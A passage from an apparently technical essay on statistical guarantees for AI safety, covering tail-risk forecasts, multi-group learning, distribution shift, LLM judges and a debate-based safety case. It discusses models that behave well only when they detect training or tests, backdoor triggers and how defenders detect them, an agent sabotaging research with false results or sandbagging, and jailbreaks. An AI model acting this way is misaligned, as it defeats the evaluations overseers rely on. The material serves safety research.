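Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast risk in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, 72% of forecasts of the worst query's risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. For misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share was 86%. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The forecasts were too low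 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other ways of conveying the same information. Forecasts were also accurate in a smaller experiment with sampled answers. Angell and colleagues later combined this kind of forecast with their importance sampling. Using 30% of a set of 7,725 paraphrased requests, they predicted the worst-case risk among the other 70% well. In both studies, the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same source. A real attacker can adapt their queries to the model, and Jones and colleagues leave such distribution shifts to later work.

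These forecasts help in deciding where to look for failures and when to worry about them, but they don't replace the 7.6 million clean test cases. The test bound requires only independent cases from each context, whereas a forecast also depends on how an unobserved tail behaves. If a model fails only when the input contains a particular cue, and none of the evaluation queries contains that cue, their failure probabilities won't reflect it and the fitted line will be wrong by an unknown amount.

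Wu and Hilton raise a version of this problem, in which a model looks for signs that it is in deployment and behaves well only in training. They suggest estimating the failure probability on a distribution that gives every possible deployment input some probability, even if it is small. Importance sampling would still have to find inputs that contain those signs. In the extreme case of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input, no feasible search finds an input with a given output, but treating the output as random gives its probability. This is why they remain interested in activation extrapolation, even though it did worse than importance sampling in their experiments.

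## Contexts too many to list and contexts never sampled

A complete list of contexts can be too long to test one by one. If a developer describes each use of a model by 20 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the user is a minor or whether the question is medical, there are 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million. To rule out a failure rate of 0.1% in each combination separately, the developer would have to test the finished model on about 17,000 cases per combination, or 18 billion in total.

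### Overlapping groups

In multi-group learning, a single example can count towards many contexts. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, gave the problem its first formal definition. All examples come from one overall distribution, and a group g is a set of inputs, such as all medical questions from minors. Groups may overlap. Write L(f | g) for the average loss of f on the inputs in g. The learner must find one predictor f for which

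L(f | g) ≤ (the smallest L(h | g) of any h in H) + ε

holds for every group in a collection G at once.

This compares each group with its own best hypothesis, as minimax regret does. With separate hospitals, conflicting labels can make that standard impossible to meet. Here all the groups share one distribution, so a predictor that gives the more likely label for every input has the lowest possible error rate in every group, although it may not be in H.

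Some other losses don't allow this. Suppose people in both groups S and T should get 1 and the rest of S should get 0, but the loss heavily penalises different answers within S. The loss on S is then lowest if all its members get 0, while the loss on T is lowest if those also in S get 1, so no predictor minimises both. Rothblum and Yona prove, under a mild condition, that a loss avoids such conflicts exactly when the best prediction for an input depends only on that input and its label probabilities.

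*Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2021) gives an algorithm that builds a list of rules. It starts with the hypothesis that has the lowest overall error. It then repeatedly searches for a group g and a hypothesis h such that h beats the current predictor on g by some margin, and puts the rule "for inputs in g, use h" at the top of the list. Each new rule changes predictions only inside g, so it lowers the overall training error by at least the margin times the group's share of the data. With a margin of 5 percentage points and no group smaller than 1% of the data, the list can't exceed 2,000 rules.

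If γ is the share of the smallest group, this algorithm needs a number of examples that grows as 1/(ε³γ²). A more complicated algorithm with a randomised predictor needs only about

log(|G|·|H|/δ)/(ε²γ).

For example, if a group can specify any subset of the 20 attributes and leave the rest open, there are 3²⁰ groups, about 3.5 billion, and every input belongs to 2²⁰ of them. With 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, ε = δ = 0.05 and γ = 1%, the formula gives 3.8 million examples, ignoring constants. A developer who cared about only one group with a 1% share would need 2.9 million, because only one example in 100 falls in that group. Covering all the other groups of at least that size adds about 30%.

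For infinite classes, *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* replaces the logarithms with VC dimensions, d_G for the class of groups and d_H for the class of hypotheses. The optimal rate is

(d_G + d_H)/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. The d_G term arises because the learner may have to find out where one hypothesis should take over from another. Suppose H contains only "always 1" and "always 0", and the label is usually 1 inside some unknown group and usually 0 outside it. H has a VC dimension of 1, but the learner still has to find the group, which can take about d_G/ε² examples.

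### The price of rare groups

This rate applies to excess error weighted by the group's share. A weighted excess of ε allows an excess of up to ε/γ within a group of share γ, so a weighted excess of 5% gives no guarantee for a group that makes up 1% of inputs. Getting within ε on that group requires a weighted excess of γε, which takes (d_G + d_H)/(γ²ε²) examples. In the example with 20 attributes, d_G is at most 21, so with d_H = 100, γ = 1% and ε = 5%, this comes to 484 million.

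If the learner can list all the groups that contain a given input, as it can with attributes, the factor falls from 1/γ² to 1/γ and the total to about 4.6 million. Nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can achieve 1/γ for every class of groups. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) studies the case where each group has a hypothesis that makes no errors on it. In that case, the dependence on accuracy also improves, from 1/ε² to 1/ε.

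Testing a finished model takes even less data. The number of test cases needed per context grows only with the logarithm of the number of contexts, so a margin of 5 points for all 3.5 billion groups at once takes about 5,000 cases per group. A random sample of 500,000 contains about that many from each group that makes up 1% of the population. If the attributes are independent and evenly split, about 3.1 million groups are at least that large, and they are the ones that specify at most six attributes.

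But a combination of all 20 attributes then makes up only one in a million cases, and at least half of these combinations won't appear in the sample. Getting 5,000 cases of each would take a sample of over 5 billion. Overlap therefore makes it feasible to check very many broad groups, but narrow groups still need about as much data as separate contexts.

The groups also have to be identifiable from the input. If nothing in a conversation reveals that the user is a minor, "minors" isn't a group in this sense. Rothblum and Yona warn that someone who wants to discriminate against a group could delete the features that define it, so others should scrutinise the choice of groups and hypotheses separately. Tosh and Hsu point out that every group lies within the distribution that supplied the data. Multi-group learning therefore divides the sampled population more finely without extending it.

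### Distributions near the list

Suppose people use the model on a distribution Q that isn't a mixture of the k sampled ones. If Q is close to some mixture M of them, part of the guarantee still holds.

The total variation distance TV(Q, M) is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and M give to any event. "The model makes an error" is one such event, so for any fixed predictor f,

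err(f, Q) ≤ err(f, M) + TV(Q, M).

On every mixture, f's error is at most OPT + ε, so its error on Q is at most OPT + ε plus the distance from Q to the nearest mixture. For example, a classifier may have a 1% error rate on patients from the known hospitals. If 95% of a clinic's patients resemble those patients and 5% are of an entirely new kind, the classifier errs on at most 6% of the clinic's patients.

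The other bound uses the density ratio. If no case is more than B times as likely under Q as under M, every event is at most B times as likely, so

err(f, Q) ≤ B·err(f, M).

If a model's error rate is 1% and the ratio is 20, its error rate at the new clinic can reach 20%. This happens if all the model's errors fall on 5% of the patients and the new clinic treats only those patients. The same calculation explains why guarantees for rare groups need more data, because restricting a distribution to a group of share γ makes each case in it 1/γ times as likely.

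Which bound is better depends on how Q differs from M. For the clinic that treats only a familiar 5% of patients, the total variation distance is 95%, so only the density ratio gives a useful bound. The distance is the better choice for the clinic where 5% of patients are entirely new, because the density ratio there is infinite. Both bounds also cover changes in the labels, because Q and M are joint distributions over inputs and correct outputs.

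Both numbers are hard to know in practice. Two large samples of documents usually share almost no documents, even when they come from the same distribution, so a lack of overlap doesn't show that the distributions differ. A developer has to either make some assumption about which differences matter or collect labelled cases from Q, which adds Q to the list.

Without any such assumption, accuracy on the sampled distributions guarantees nothing about a new one. Suppose the 50 known hospitals treat only adults and the 51st treats only children. The total variation distance is 1 and the density ratio is infinite, so both bounds are useless. A different bound would not help. Two possible worlds could have the same correct labels for adults but opposite labels for every child. The training and test data are identical in both worlds, so any learner behaves the same way in both. If its classifier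 errs on 10% of children in one world, it errs on 90% in the other. Even perfect accuracy on unlimited data from adults would not show which world is the real one.

### Contexts drawn at random

One possible assumption is that the contexts are random draws from a larger population. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) makes this assumption for learners that face many related tasks. If a hypothesis class contains good solutions to enough randomly drawn tasks, it is likely to contain good solutions to new tasks from the same population.

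For a finished model, the calculation is the same as for a test with no failures, except that each context counts as one case. If the model does well at every one of 50 randomly chosen hospitals, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence that it does badly at fewer than 6% of hospitals. Lowering that bound below 1% takes about 300 hospitals. Testing more patients from the same 50 hospitals only makes it clearer that the model does well at those 50.

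Sampling hospitals still gives no bound on the error at the worst one. If the model fails completely at 1% of hospitals, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of including none of them. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) note that minimising the worst error over unseen contexts is impossible unless the ways contexts can differ are restricted. They instead minimise a quantile of the error across contexts, such as the level it stays below in 90% of them. One of their examples is a set of wildlife photographs, where each camera's location is a context and the model has to recognise animals at new locations.

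Eastwood and colleagues prove that the quantile estimated from the training contexts approaches the true one, for all predictors in the class at once, as the number of contexts and the number of examples in each grow. The result allows the contexts to differ in any way, but a tight bound requires many of them. Their algorithm also smooths the observed errors, so the estimated distribution extends beyond the worst context seen in training. How far it extends depends on the smoothing rule, and the right rule can't be determined from the data.

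The assumption that contexts are drawn at random is hard to satisfy. Hospitals that agree to share records may be better organised than the rest. For a general-purpose model, the next context may be a product that nobody had thought of when the developer collected the data, and it is unclear what population that product would be drawn from.

### Inputs that somebody chooses

A user who wants the model to fail can search for a bad input and then use it every time. That user's distribution has all its weight on one input, so a failure rate of one in a million under ordinary use is almost no evidence of how often the model fails for that user. If attackers send a fraction *a* of all queries, the total variation bound limits the overall failure rate to the ordinary rate plus *a*. With one attacker in 1,000 users, each sending equally many queries, that adds at most 0.1 percentage points. But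 the overall rate is the wrong measure when the attackers are the people most likely to misuse a dangerous answer.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an attacker who can alter the model itself. In their game, the attacker first chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model f. One input is then drawn at random as the trigger. The attacker replaces f with a model f* from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Here ε measures how much the attacker changed the model, not excess error. A defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, and must tell which pair it received.

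The defender can collect the model's answers on other random inputs, use them to predict its answer on the suspicious one, and raise an alarm if the prediction is wrong. Accurate prediction takes many more than d inputs, where d is the VC dimension of the class. But these inputs must also avoid the places where f and f* differ, so their number must be far smaller than 1/ε. Both conditions can hold only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Christiano and colleagues prove that any successful defense requires this. If the class can label d equally common inputs in every possible way, an attacker can change one label, which affects a fraction 1/d of inputs, and the altered model looks like any other member of the class.

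VC dimension matters here because the defender has to judge a single input, whereas it doesn't matter when a tester measures the failure rate of a finished model. For the network with a billion weights and d = 10¹², this defence would work only if the attacker's change affected far less than one input in a trillion. If f and f* agree on n random inputs, that only shows that they differ on at most about 3/n of inputs, so confirming such a small ε would take trillions of comparisons.

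Limits on computing time make the problem even harder. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of practical size. The theorem also requires the trigger to be chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it freely could make detection impossible.

Test cases can be unrepresentative even without an attacker. In measurements from 2025 and 2026, language models often recognised tests. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will have a lower failure rate in tests than in use.

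### When a judge supplies the labels

The bounds so far assume correct labels. For a language model's answers, the label often comes from another model acting as a judge. Let p be the true failure rate, s the fraction of failures that the judge catches, and a the fraction of good answers that it wrongly flags. The judge then flags a fraction

p·s + (1 − p)·a

of all answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses an equivalent formula for accuracy to show that the raw rate is generally biased. If a model fails 5% of the time, and the judge catches 80% of failures and flags 10% of good answers, it flags 13.5% of answers in total.

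When failures are rare, most of the answers a judge flags are false alarms. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, a judge that catches 80% of failures and flags only 1% of good answers produces about 12 false alarms for each failure it catches. People can review the flagged answers, but they won't see the failures that the judge missed. With this judge, ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% in each of 100 contexts takes 9,500 clean cases per context, instead of the 7,600 needed if the judge caught every failure. The increase is small, but it assumes that the judge catches 80% of this particular model's failures in each context. If the judge always misses some kind of failure, more test cases won't reveal it.

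The judge's error can enter a training guarantee twice. Suppose the judge mislabels at most a fraction η of cases in any context. The hypothesis that achieves OPT on the true labels has an error of at most OPT + η on the judge's labels, so the learner's predictor has an error of at most OPT + η + ε on those labels. Its error on the true labels can be higher by another η, for a total of

OPT + ε + 2η.

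More data reduces ε but leaves η unchanged. With η = 17%, close to the best certified error rate that Lamb and colleagues obtained for safety judges, the judge's errors alone add 34 percentage points to the bound. The actual effect may be much smaller, especially if the judge's mistakes are random. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous because a model can learn them.

A developer who knows s and a can correct a measured failure rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both from a set of answers with human labels, then computing

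p = (flagged rate − a)/(s − a).

In the example, the corrected failure rate is (13.5% − 10%)/(80% − 10%), which equals the true 5%. But the correction magnifies estimation errors when the judge is weak. If the developer estimates the false-alarm rate as 11% instead of 10%, the corrected failure rate is 3.6%. With a judge that catches 55% of failures and flags 45% of good answers, the same one-point error gives a corrected failure rate of −5.6%.

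Calibration on one model may not carry over to another. Fiedler had two judge models grade answers to biology questions from two smaller language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. For the first judge, s − a was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and for the second it was 0.18 and 0.53. Using one calibration for both models could even rank the less accurate model higher with high confidence. If judges vary as much between contexts as between models, a developer needs human labels from every context, and the cost of those labels again grows with k.

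### Safety cases and research agendas

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. Most of the paper's authors work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The agent learns through debates in which a second player looks for flaws in its claims and simulated human judges decide who is right.

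The argument has four main claims: training has brought the players close to the best strategies in the game; those strategies give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases; continued training keeps the error rate below a limit ε during deployment; and the setting can tolerate that many errors. The argument therefore depends on an average error rate, but Buhl and colleagues don't assume that the training data already cover every context. The agent keeps training on the questions it meets in deployment, so the data change as the agent's use changes.

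This works only if the company can tolerate mistakes while the agent adapts. With a perfect training objective, the agent's total loss over T decisions exceeds an aligned system's by at most order ρ·m·√T, where ρ is the largest possible loss from one decision and m is the number of decisions between updates. The average excess loss per decision falls as 1/√T, but if one decision can cause a disaster, ρ is so large that the bound gives no useful guarantee.

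Buhl and colleagues also assume that the agent may place its remaining errors where they do the most damage, rather than at random. If it takes 10,000 actions before a reset and 0.1% of them are wrong, the developer has to show that about ten errors could not cause an unacceptable outcome, even if an adversary had planned them together. To make this plausible, the developer in their sketch confines the agent to an offline datacentre, resets it regularly, and checks its final paper several times.

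The sketch has gaps where the statistical premises are weak. The judges' systematic errors must be small, because training tends to average out random errors but not shared biases. The developer also has to show that the agent isn't deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reward, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Buhl and colleagues say a strong safety case of this kind isn't currently possible.

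UK AISI uses such sketches to find gaps and turn them into well-defined research problems. It says its Alignment Project, a fund launched in 2025 with other governments, companies and charities, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the fund's research agenda, argues that average-case evidence gives little assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare but unsafe states, and that training data leave a model's behaviour on other inputs undetermined. A companion page, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, lists the further problem of agents that learn to behave differently in deployment than in training.

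Several of the agenda's open questions assume a guarantee that holds in all but a fraction ε of cases. One is how to limit what a system can do in the remaining cases. Another is whether researchers can get a model to reveal the contexts in which it would misbehave, so that developers can add them to the training data before anyone encounters them in use. The agenda also includes the problem of proving a PAC-Bayes or compression bound on the probability that some jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safety training, still works. For attacks that adapt to the model, it proposes studying a variant of the Littlestone dimension, which describes learning against an opponent.
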